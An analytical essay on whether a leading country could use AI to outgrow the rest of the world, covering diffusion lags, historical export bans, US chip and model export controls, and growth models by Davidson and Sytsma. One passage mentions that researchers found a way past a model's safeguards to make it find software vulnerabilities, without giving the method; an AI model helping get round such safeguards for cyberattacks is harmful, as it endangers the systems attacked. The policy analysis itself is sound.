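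An AI project could instead keep its discoveries secret and use them to improve its own system, so that its knowledge builds on itself without helping anyone else. Civilisations that had little contact did end up with very different levels of technology. Before Columbus, the Americas were far behind Europe. Today's AI companies look more like trading countries than isolated civilisations, as R1's quick arrival after o1 shows. They publish results, sell their models and employ people who later work for rivals, but a secretive project could do much less of all three.

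One reply to Davidson is that automation would close some of these channels even if nobody intended it. Knowledge can leak when researchers talk to friends, change jobs or work for foreign governments. A laboratory where AI systems did nearly all the research would have few people who knew anything worth leaking, and its AI systems might also be better at stopping hackers. Engineers elsewhere could still buy its products and take them apart, but if they worked at human speed while the leader's economy grew a hundred times faster than today's, each product would be obsolete before they had copied it.

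Losing spies and talkative staff as sources might not matter much if most technology spreads through sales and publications. Faster growth would also bring faster shipping and quicker adoption of new products. And if followers also have capable AI, it is unclear why copying would speed up less than inventing, since copiers have a working example to study and inventors don't.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on what AI the followers can use. Suppose a new machine takes human engineers a year to copy and the leader's economy doubles every three months. Without AI, followers finish four doublings behind. If AI makes them ten times as fast, they finish in about five weeks, 0.4 doublings behind.

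German firms could probably get that help if several American companies competed to sell their best models. If only one company sold such models, it would have good reason to forbid customers from using them to copy its inventions. German firms might then have to rely on models six months behind the frontier. That handicap would be small if software were improving slowly, but very large during a rapid acceleration in AI research. If the acceleration ended before the leader had built most of its new factories, followers could get nearly equal AI in time to build their own.

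## Can export controls and secrecy lengthen the lag?

Governments can probably lengthen the lag in hardware by restricting exports, but there is little evidence that they have added more than a few months to the lag in AI capability. Britain tried for over a century to keep its industrial methods at home, and other countries got them anyway. American controls on AI chips are probably harder to evade than Britain's were, but Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones. An extra year of delay hardly matters at today's growth rates, but if the leading economy doubled every six months, it would double twice in that year.

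### Britain's bans on emigrants and machines

Parliament restricted skilled workers decades before it restricted machines. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, describes a 1718 act that barred artisans from going abroad. In 1774 Parliament banned the export of textile machines and plans, according to the BBC's *Industrial espionage*. In the mid-1780s it extended the machinery ban to the tools of the metal industries.

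Many workers left Britain illegally and introduced its methods abroad, according to the textbook *A History of Western Society*. One was William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter who built textile machinery in what is now Belgium. British inventors also took out patents in France while the bans were in force. *British-French Technology Transfer from the Revolution to Louis Philippe (1791-1844)* (Nuvolari, Tortorici and Vasta, 2023) uses those patents to trace how the technology spread from Britain to France.

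Smugglers took machinery out of England despite export bans. The mathematician Charles Babbage reported in the 1830s, in a chapter reprinted by HackerNoon, that insurance for smuggling it cost 30 to 40%. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post, adds that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports because the customs service was too weak to stop them.

The ban therefore worked more like a tax of about a third on foreign buyers than like a delay. A tax can still slow a follower that needs many machines. In the earlier example of machines that make more machines, the stock doubles every 13 months. If a follower must pay 35% more for every machine, its stock doubles every 17 months. After five years it has about half as many machines as a country that started with the same number and paid the normal price. This disadvantage ends once the follower can make the machines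 itself.

*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy 1977) examines the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated the bans. It concludes that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite the officials' ingenuity. Parliament repealed the emigration ban in 1825 but kept the machinery ban until 1843. In between, mechanics could legally move to France and build machines there that British manufacturers could not legally export.

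The machinery ban also created conflict between British industries. In *On the Exportation of Machinery*, Babbage complained that it harmed machine makers to benefit the manufacturers who used their machines.

It is hard to say how many years the bans added to the lag, because nobody can observe how fast British methods would have spread without them. The bans are also an imperfect guide to modern controls. According to the blog post, many foreign companies now obey American export rules for fear of penalties. Chipmaking equipment also has thousands of parts, some from other countries, while early spinning machines were simple enough to copy.

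### Controls on AI chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Companies need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which for three years normally refused. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from getting enough computing power to develop and use the most capable models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

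The rules have loosened and tightened several times since. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that earlier rules had allowed, according to the forum post *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China*. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for the much stronger H200 case by case, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). China can buy at most half as many H200s as American customers do and can't use them for military purposes, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. The decision did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

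A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments. Sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means the equivalent of about 760 H200 chips or more, which is very small for a modern AI data centre. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

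The same rule requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. The Commerce Department thinks chips sold to these countries are unusually likely to end up elsewhere, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

### What the chip controls have achieved

Chinese companies have had several ways round the controls, including buying through foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) reports that BIS said in May 2026 guidance that such purchases had needed a licence since November 2023. But Chris McGuire, a former US official, argues in Al Jazeera's *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms* that the shipments had been legal because BIS had never clearly stated which rules it was enforcing. He also says they included Blackwell chips.

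Smuggling may have added many more chips. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that American officials have been investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, since 2024 as part of a wider inquiry into firms suspected of diverting chips to China. CyberScoop reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. At $30,000 per chip, $12 billion would buy 400,000 chips, but nobody has publicly established how many reached China. Some members of Congress suspect that officials mishandled the case, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for the records.

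China also makes its own chips. According to *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the data-centre contractor Introl, Chinese factories can produce the equivalent of about 450,000 H200s in 2026, and the January 2026 rule would let China buy up to 900,000 more. Buying the full quota would triple its supply.

Beijing instead discouraged its AI companies from buying H200s, to steer demand towards Chinese chipmakers (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, also said that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). If Chinese supply doubles every nine months, like the computing capacity the world adds each quarter, it takes 14 months to triple. Refusing the whole quota would therefore set China back about 14 months, so some of its hardware lag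 may come from its own industrial policy.

Stockpiled chips help a follower only briefly. Companies that bought chips through foreign subsidiaries can keep using them, according to McGuire's account of the May guidance. But if the leader's computing power doubles every nine months, the computing power of a fixed stock of chips falls by half relative to the leader's in nine months and by three quarters in 18 months.

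China has about a seventh of the computing power of the United States, which puts it roughly two years behind. Export controls can't account for the whole lag, because the largest American technology companies are spending about $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and would probably have bought more chips than their Chinese rivals anyway. If China would have had twice as much computing power without the controls, and the American total had stayed the same, the controls account for nine months of the lag. If China would have had 50% more, they account for about five months.

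The effect of export controls on AI capability is even harder to isolate. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the gap narrowed as the controls tightened, so the controls failed. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* argues that the controls have widened the gap in computing power. Both could be right, because a country's models can catch up even as it falls behind in computing power.

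We can't tell from either trend what would have happened without the controls. Chinese developers were also learning from published methods and from the answers of American models, which could have hidden the effect of a chip shortage. The controls also took time to have any effect because companies could keep training on chips they already owned. And if progress speeds up, a seven-month lag represents more progress. It equals 1.3 doublings if the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every five and a half months, and two if it doubles every three and a half.

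The controls have probably added between zero and seven months to the average capability lag. If they had added more than the full seven months, Chinese models would have been ahead of American ones without them. That is possible but unlikely, since Chinese developers had often reproduced methods that American companies introduced. The controls may have had a larger effect on how many copies of their models Chinese companies can run, which matters more for output.

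### Controls on models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), this was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

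The government worried that users could get past Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same ones, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. If so, withholding Fable could not have kept the ability to find those vulnerabilities from anyone abroad.

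The order did little to put other countries further behind, because American customers lost access too for two weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations, numbering more than 100 according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access worldwide the next day. A ban lengthens followers' deployment lag only if it exempts the leader's own companies, and for most of the period this one exempted nobody outside Anthropic.

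It is also unclear whether the order was legal. Customers send questions to Anthropic's servers and receive answers, but the model's weights never leave the servers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this counts as releasing the technology to them. The government could argue that distillation lets users extract the model's abilities. But under American export rules, giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as exporting its source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

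The government has also controlled releases in other ways. In June, OpenAI agreed under pressure to release its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of government-vetted organisations, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the resulting arrangement as licensing in practice. In October, when Conner wrote, the government had not published its framework, and it was unclear which models the framework covered or whether companies could share them with foreign governments. If the government routinely let American companies use new models some months before anyone else, that could lengthen the lag more than the June order did.

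Neither export controls nor secrecy restricts access to models that anyone can download. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of certain advanced models but exempted openly released ones, according to the forum post *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally removed the controls on weights in November 2026. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so controls can work only at certain points in the process.

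A company that keeps its best models to itself also lengthens followers' lag, even without export controls. Secrecy is harder to maintain for physical products. Forethought considers it unrealistic to prevent another country from getting at least one robot or chip to take apart.

### Blocking diffusion takes coordination

In the Forethought essay, Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. American companies would profit from selling AI services and machines abroad, so the government would have to block many sales that would make the country richer.

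Controls on chips have already caused conflict. The January 2025 rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but the government dropped it amid protests from industry and allied countries, as Morrison Foerster reports. Nvidia welcomed the decision to let it sell H200s to China. The government is divided over chip sales, and according to BIS's announcement of the November 2026 rule, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Controls on most of what an AI economy makes would probably cause far more conflict than controls on one kind of product.

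Davidson discusses two groups that might still try. A small group that seized power could use obedient AI systems to run the government and block trade. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. China could lead a similar bloc if it had the best AI. Davidson thinks many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies, so an alliance of democracies is easier to justify than a country acting alone. Such an alliance would also have less need to trade with outsiders, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output and make the most advanced chip-making machines.

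Members might hesitate for fear that part of the bloc would later break away and outgrow the rest in the same way. Davidson suggests that a shared ideology, or AI systems that enforce the members' promises, could reassure them.

Cutting off trade would be expensive at first, but a fast-growing economy would recover sooner. Davidson imagines a sudden break that reduces every country's output to a third of its previous level. An economy that doubles every 16 years would need 25 years to recover, while one that doubles every six months would need less than ten months. A government might accept the shorter setback in exchange for a lasting advantage over its rivals.

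### The value of an extra year

If the leading economy doubles every six months, adding 12 months to the lag adds two doublings to its lead. Under a pure delay, this quadruples the ratio of the leader's economy to the follower's. If the leading economy doubles every 16 years, the same 12 months increase that ratio by about 4%.

The table starts from a lag of seven months, the average for Chinese AI models, and a leading economy that produces a quarter of world output. It assumes that all other countries have the same lag and otherwise do not grow.

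| Leader's doubling time | Lag | Leader's level relative to followers', pure delay | Leader's level relative to followers', gradual catch-up | Leader's share of world output, pure delay | Leader's share of world output, gradual catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 years | 7 months | 1.03 | 1.03 | 25% | 25% |
| 16 years | 19 months | 1.07 | 1.07 | 26% | 26% |
| 6 months | 7 months | 2.2 | 1.8 | 43% | 38% |
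| 6 months | 19 months | 9.0 | 3.2 | 75% | 52% |

If the leading economy doubles every six months, the extra year of lag takes it past half of world output in both models, though the gain is much smaller when catch-up is gradual.

Controls can also slow the leader, because it loses foreign customers and suppliers. Suppose they lengthen its doubling time from six months to seven. With a 19-month lag and a pure delay, the leader still ends up 6.6 times as far along as its followers, compared with 2.2 times without controls. Its share of the world economy is therefore larger, but its own economy grows 11-fold in two years instead of 16-fold.

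The example also assumes that controls would still add a full year during a boom. Capable AI could shorten that delay if followers spend it designing substitutes, but the delay is harder to avoid if they have to build factories without the leader's machines.

### Do controls speed up rivals' own industries?

A country that can't buy a product has a stronger reason to learn to make it. Some of the best evidence comes from the Napoleonic Wars, which disrupted trade with Britain more in some parts of the French Empire than in others between 1803 and 1815. In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, Juhász (2015) found that regions better protected from British trade expanded their mechanised cotton spinning more. In the long run, the places that had gained more spinning capacity also had more productive spinning firms.

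This case resembles a ban on selling chips more than a ban on selling the equipment to make them. The French regions benefited because British competitors found it harder to reach their markets, while knowledge of how to build spinning machines had already reached France. American controls also cover chip-making equipment, so a Chinese chipmaker gets more customers but has to work with worse tools.

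Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls have pushed China to build a cheaper, self-sufficient AI industry and give its models away. Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. The Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 the day after the order against Anthropic and advertised that anyone could download it across borders. A Japanese company promoted its model as free of "the risk of export controls".

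Low prices alone could explain much of this growth, but the June order gave foreign customers a new reason to worry about depending on American AI. If they switch to models that the United States can't withdraw, later American controls will do less to lengthen their lag. China could also impose its own controls. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and leads in batteries and industrial robots, so it could delay American companies in a boom based on factories.

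China's reluctance to buy H200s suggests that it would keep building its own chip industry even if the United States sold it more chips. Export controls didn't start this effort, but they have probably sped it up.

Whether export controls help or hurt the leader depends on when the boom starts. A chip plant takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build. If controls begin five years before the boom, followers may have their own plants by the time growth speeds up, and the controls may add little to the lag. The American chip controls are already four years old. If controls begin once the leading economy is doubling every six months, that economy would double ten times during five years of construction, unless AI also helped the followers build faster.

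## Can a lead keep widening even though technology spreads?

A lead can keep widening while technology spreads if growth keeps speeding up, or if the leader learns so much from using AI that its technology improves faster than followers can copy it. The lag ratio can miss both cases because it assumes steady growth. It also assumes that a boom grows fastest where it starts, although other countries may have better conditions for growth.

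### Growth that keeps speeding up

When two economies follow the same path at a steady growth rate, a fixed lag produces a fixed gap. In the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest, Davidson considers superexponential growth instead. Because an automated economy can turn its output into more workers, he expects growth to get faster as the economy gets larger, although he notes that most economists don't expect a big acceleration. He illustrates the idea with the equation

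Y = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y is output, Y₀ is output at the start, t is the time since then, and k sets how strongly size raises growth. Output becomes infinite when kY₀t reaches 1, so the equation must break down some time before that limit.

A larger economy reaches its limit sooner. But any economy with R years left before its limit produces 1/(kR), whatever its size at the start. A smaller country is therefore on the same path as a larger one, a fixed number of years behind. If the follower is L years behind and the leader has R years left, the leader's output is

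1 + L/R

times the follower's. The table shows what happens to a lead of six months.

| Time left before the leader's limit | Leader's doubling time at its current growth rate | Leader's output relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.5 years | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 4 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 3 weeks | 7 |

The follower stays six months behind throughout, but the gap in output grows from 10% to sevenfold.

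The steady-growth formula would exaggerate this gap. With a month left, the six-month lag is almost nine times the leader's current doubling time, so the formula would put the leader about 400 times ahead. The leader is only seven times ahead because it grew much more slowly for most of those six months.

Davidson's own example has this problem. In a footnote to the Forethought essay, he imagines a leader with 50% more output than its follower, which puts it 14 years ahead at 3% growth. He calculates that if output eventually doubles every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. But output would have to keep doubling every two years for 14 years. On his curve, the leader would be only about six times as large when its doubling time reached two years. It would be 128 times as large about 40 days before the limit, when output was doubling every four weeks.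 Davidson thinks doublings in weeks are plausible eventually, so his argument still holds, but it requires much faster growth than the footnote suggests.

Growth can also speed up without heading for such a limit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) studies AI systems that help build better AI systems. He finds that capability can approach infinity in a finite time only if the "generation time", the time each round of improvement takes, falls rapidly towards zero. He expects superexponential progress to end when the rounds can't get any shorter. Robots and factories also take time to build, so the same argument should apply to economic output.

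If growth then settles at a steady rate, the gap stops widening once the follower reaches that rate too. The pure-delay formula applies again, using the shortest doubling time the economies reach. A six-month lead becomes a gap of about 1.4 times if the doubling time settles at a year, 4 times if it settles at three months, and 64 times if it settles at one month.

### When the follower can copy

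Davidson's equation leaves out copying, which would shorten the six-month lag. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that does its own research and also closes about a tenth of the capability gap each month by copying the leader. Capability runs from 0, for AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1, covering the second half of that distance in the last three months.

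The follower starts six months behind, with a capability gap of about 0.06 on this scale. With Gan's equations and starting values, the lag shrinks only to about five months by the time the leader reaches 1, while the gap grows to about 0.65. The lead in capability therefore widens about elevenfold even though the follower keeps copying and its lag in months gets shorter. This scenario is illustrative, and the gap is in capability, not output.

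A leader with more chips can stay ahead for longer than the follower's lag in months suggests. Gan assumes that a follower six months behind would take 12 months to reach a leader that had halted. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. For both to hold, the follower must initially get about 81% of its progress from copying, which slows as the gap narrows. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

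### Trade and blocs with more than half of world output

In Davidson's equation, a larger economy grows faster because it has more output to reinvest. But countries that trade extensively can grow as one economy, so their combined size matters more than the size of each country.

This is a problem for a leader with a quarter of world output, like the United States. Suppose every country gets the new technology at the same time, and the United States would take 30 years to reach its limit by itself. The rest of the world, with three times the output, would take ten years if those countries traded with each other. After nine years, their output would have grown tenfold and American output by only about 43%. The American share of world output would have fallen from 25% to less than 5%.

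Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. A lead in AI might take one country past that point. If China, which produces about 20% of world output, grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world, as Davidson says Britain did, its share would rise to two thirds. A threefold relative gain, closer to what Britain achieved between 1700 and 1870, would raise China's share to 43%, still short of half.

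He doubts that the United States could get past half by making good deals with one country at a time. If it refused to trade while the others traded with each other, its share would shrink, so it would have little bargaining power. A bloc that already had more than half would have much more, and could threaten to stop trading unless it got terms that let it keep pulling ahead. It could also reduce trade gradually, so that its growth slowed for a while but its output never fell.

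But having just over half gives little advantage until growth becomes extremely fast. The table applies Davidson's equation to blocs that would each reach their limit in ten years, and treats the rest of the world as a single rival bloc.

| Bloc's starting share of world output | Lead over the rest of the world | Time left before the limit when the bloc reaches 90% of world output | Doubling time at that point |
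|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 5 months | 19 days | 13 days |
| 60% | 5 years | 7.5 months | 5 months |
| 75% | 20 years | 2.5 years | 21 months |

A bloc that starts with 51% of world output ends up with only about 57% if the doubling time never falls below a year, and about 76% if it falls to three months. A bloc that starts with 60% would pass 90% in either case, if it shares little technology with outsiders. Davidson considers the spread of technology the strongest objection to his argument.

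### Unclaimed resources

A leader could also pull ahead by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson notes that capturing all of the Sun's energy could raise economic output about a billionfold, if there were enough raw materials to use it.

Claiming resources in space would widen the lead only if the first country to arrive could take a larger share of them than its share of world output. If countries claimed resources in proportion to their output, a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of the resources, and its share would stay the same. The claims could still make an existing lead permanent. Davidson leaves open whether the first arrival could take nearly everything. Other countries would have a strong reason to stop the leader if they expected it to dominate them afterwards, although it might promise to respect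 their independence.

Economic size doesn't automatically bring political control. In an exchange published with the Forethought essay, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he should have addressed this. He replied that a country holding nearly all the resources in space would control the long-run future even if a few states on Earth remained independent. More speculatively, he thought a large enough lead in technology would eventually let that country disable those states' nuclear forces.

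### Learning from use

A lead can also widen because the leader uses its technology more. A company that runs a million robots sees more of their mistakes than one that runs a thousand. It can use what it learns to build better robots, which then attract more customers.

Sytsma's RAND report models this for two blocs, a leader and a follower. The model tracks the gaps between them in technology, deployment and hardware, all measured in logarithms. Once the leader's initial advantages have faded, and if hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps change each year as follows:

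change in technology gap = u × deployment gap − p × technology gap

change in deployment gap = v × technology gap − q × deployment gap

Here u is how much the leader learns from extra deployment, and v is how much better technology increases deployment. The other two numbers describe catching up: p is how fast copying closes the technology gap, and q is how fast the deployment gap closes by itself. If p and q are both positive, the lead widens when

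u × v > p × q

Suppose each gap would halve every four years if nothing renewed it, which makes p and q about 0.17. If u and v are both 0.1, the lead disappears. If they are both 0.3, the lead widens even though copying is just as fast, and a twofold lead in both technology and deployment becomes fourfold in about five and a half years.

The technology gap can also widen without learning from deployment if better AI makes it easier to develop still better AI, which makes p negative in the equations. Because the gaps are logarithms, the leader's advantage then grows very quickly. If p is −0.5 and there is no learning from deployment, a twofold lead becomes fourfold in 1.4 years and 16-fold in 2.8 years.

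Scarce hardware slows this process at first, because the leader can't run AI on more chips than it has. But the leader also earns more and can spend the extra income on chips and data centres, which let it deploy more AI, learn more and earn still more. Suppose the technology and hardware gaps would each close at 20% a year on their own, u is 0.9 and other investment adjusts quickly. In the model, the lead then widens if the response of hardware investment to the income gap is above about 0.036. This threshold is within Sytsma's range of 0.003 to 0.1, which corresponds to spending between 0.3% and 10% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure.

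Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that such feedback keeps widening. Unlike Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", the term doesn't imply that the leader can use force to dominate anyone.

### How often the lead widens

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values, giving the leader a temporary head start of 3 to 24 months. The two blocs converged in 20% to 24% of runs, depending on the scenario. The table shows how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to open a gap that large in that time.

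| Head start | Hundredfold gap, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 39% | 46% |
| 6 months | 45% | 53% |
| 12 months | 46% | 57% |
| 24 months | 58% | 62% |

In the remaining runs, the lead was widening but hadn't reached a hundredfold. A longer head start hardly changed how often the blocs converged, but it made very large gaps more common.

These percentages mostly reflect the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not estimates of how likely a hundredfold gap is. The model draws the value for self-reinforcing technology evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and this choice alone makes technology self-reinforcing in about five out of eight runs. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-reinforcing technology.

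About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had self-reinforcing technology, and roughly 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did (about 5%). At those rates, if the range had made technology self-reinforcing in one run out of four instead of five out of eight, about a quarter of all runs would have reached a hundredfold gap instead of half.

The upper end of the range, 0.50, also depends on guesses. Sytsma starts with software that doubles in efficiency every six months and assumes that automated research speeds this up fourfold. He also assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after others copy its advances. If less remained, the gap would widen more slowly or even close.

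The ranges for learning from deployment also favour a widening lead. With no evidence to narrow them down, Sytsma draws u and v evenly between 0 and 1. About two thirds of these pairs have a product above 0.108, the highest value of p × q in the model. So when hardware is plentiful, learning would usually outpace even the fastest copying the model allows. In the model runs, however, deployment soon hit hardware limits, and only two runs reached a hundredfold gap mainly through learning from deployment. In the other 80 runs that reached that gap without self-reinforcing technology, the main cause was reinvestment in hardware.

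The simulations are better evidence about what causes a lead to widen than about how likely that is. They also leave out trade in goods and services between the blocs. Trade could help the follower by giving it access to the leader's products, but Sytsma notes that this access might also weaken the follower's incentive to develop its own technology.

### Slowing the leader down

Sytsma also tests whether the follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader's income reaches five times its own. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to chips and other supplies to slow its research and its use of AI. The other, "ecosystem containment", keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap within 20 years.

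| Policy | Self-reinforcing technology | No self-reinforcing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works much better when the lead depends on accumulating hardware, because cutting off supplies directly interrupts that process. When technology improves itself, denial mostly delays the gap. Strong denial added an average of 1.3 years before a hundredfold gap when technology improved itself, compared with 6.9 years when the lead depended on hardware.

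The policy has a low success rate against self-reinforcing technology partly because its effect is small. Strong denial lowers the self-reinforcement value by 0.06, but that value can be as high as 0.50, so it stays positive in most runs. The results without self-reinforcement come from only about 80 runs.

When technology is self-reinforcing, acting earlier helps, and strong denial that begins while the lead is still small prevents a hundredfold gap in about 25% of cases. There may be several years to act. Sytsma reports that the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it, though some runs reached that gap in three years.

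The model applies these policies at no cost to the follower and leaves out how a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income could enforce them. The bloc might manage if it controlled something the leader couldn't quickly replace, such as refined rare earths or chip-making machines. Even successful denial could leave the follower far behind. Without self-reinforcing technology, strong denial kept the final income gap below fiftyfold in 85.5% of cases, but a gap of 20 or 30 to one would also fall below that threshold.

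### Growth away from the place of origin

The country that invents the technology may not grow fastest. Hanson argues in *Flexible Law Wins* that a technology's place of origin matters less than people in the technology industry assume. He thinks it matters more whether a place has the inputs the new growth mode needs and strong demand for what that mode produces. Both would favour prosperous economies with a good mix of industries.

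He suggests that flexible law may matter most. He expects the next growth mode to transform the economy within about five years, and some countries take longer than that to agree on a small regulatory change. New industries would grow first in places where companies could start without permission, or where they needed to persuade only a few officials. Governments would also have to commit to keeping the new rules, because investors won't trust a change the next government could easily reverse.

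Hanson gives no data to rank these factors, but some historical evidence supports separating invention from growth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that past technological revolutions changed the balance between great powers mainly through broad adoption. In his view, countries gained when their institutions could spread a technology through the whole economy, whether or not those countries had pioneered it.

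Current AI use fits only part of Hanson's argument. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) finds that Singapore uses Anthropic's Claude 4.6 times as much as its population would suggest, and Canada 2.9 times. The ratios for India and Nigeria are 0.27 and 0.2. Use rises strongly with income across countries, which supports Hanson's point about prosperous economies more than his point about flexible law. The report warns that this uneven use could reverse the recent convergence between rich and poor countries.

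A country that starts late can overtake the inventing country by building faster. In the earlier example of machines that make more machines, the economy doubles every 13 months if new facilities take six months to build, and every 27 months if they take three years. Suppose slow permits mean the inventing country takes three years to build, while another country with an economy of the same size adopts the technology two years later but builds in six months. The second country catches up just under four years after the boom begins, and then pulls ahead.

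This would be harder for a smaller country. If it began with a tenth of the inventing country's output, it would have to grow about 280-fold over almost 11 years to catch up. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the world could build on only about 100 times as much land as it does now, so a small country might run out of land before it caught up, unless it used land much more efficiently or expanded abroad.

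Countries can also grow faster by consuming less. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that authoritarian countries would reinvest more of their output or ignore environmental rules, shifting industrial power away from democracies. By Binder's figures, an automated economy that reinvests everything doubles in about a year, while one that reinvests half takes 20 months. If one country reinvested half its output and another started at the same size a year later but reinvested everything, the second would overtake the first about two and a half years after the first started.

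Low consumption and quick permits aren't enough if a country can't get the machines. A government could approve a robot factory in a week, but the factory would have to wait if export controls kept chips out. Controls matter less to a country like China that can make many of the inputs itself. Sytsma points out that China's ability to build infrastructure and deploy technology on a large scale could give it an economic advantage even if the best AI models came from elsewhere.
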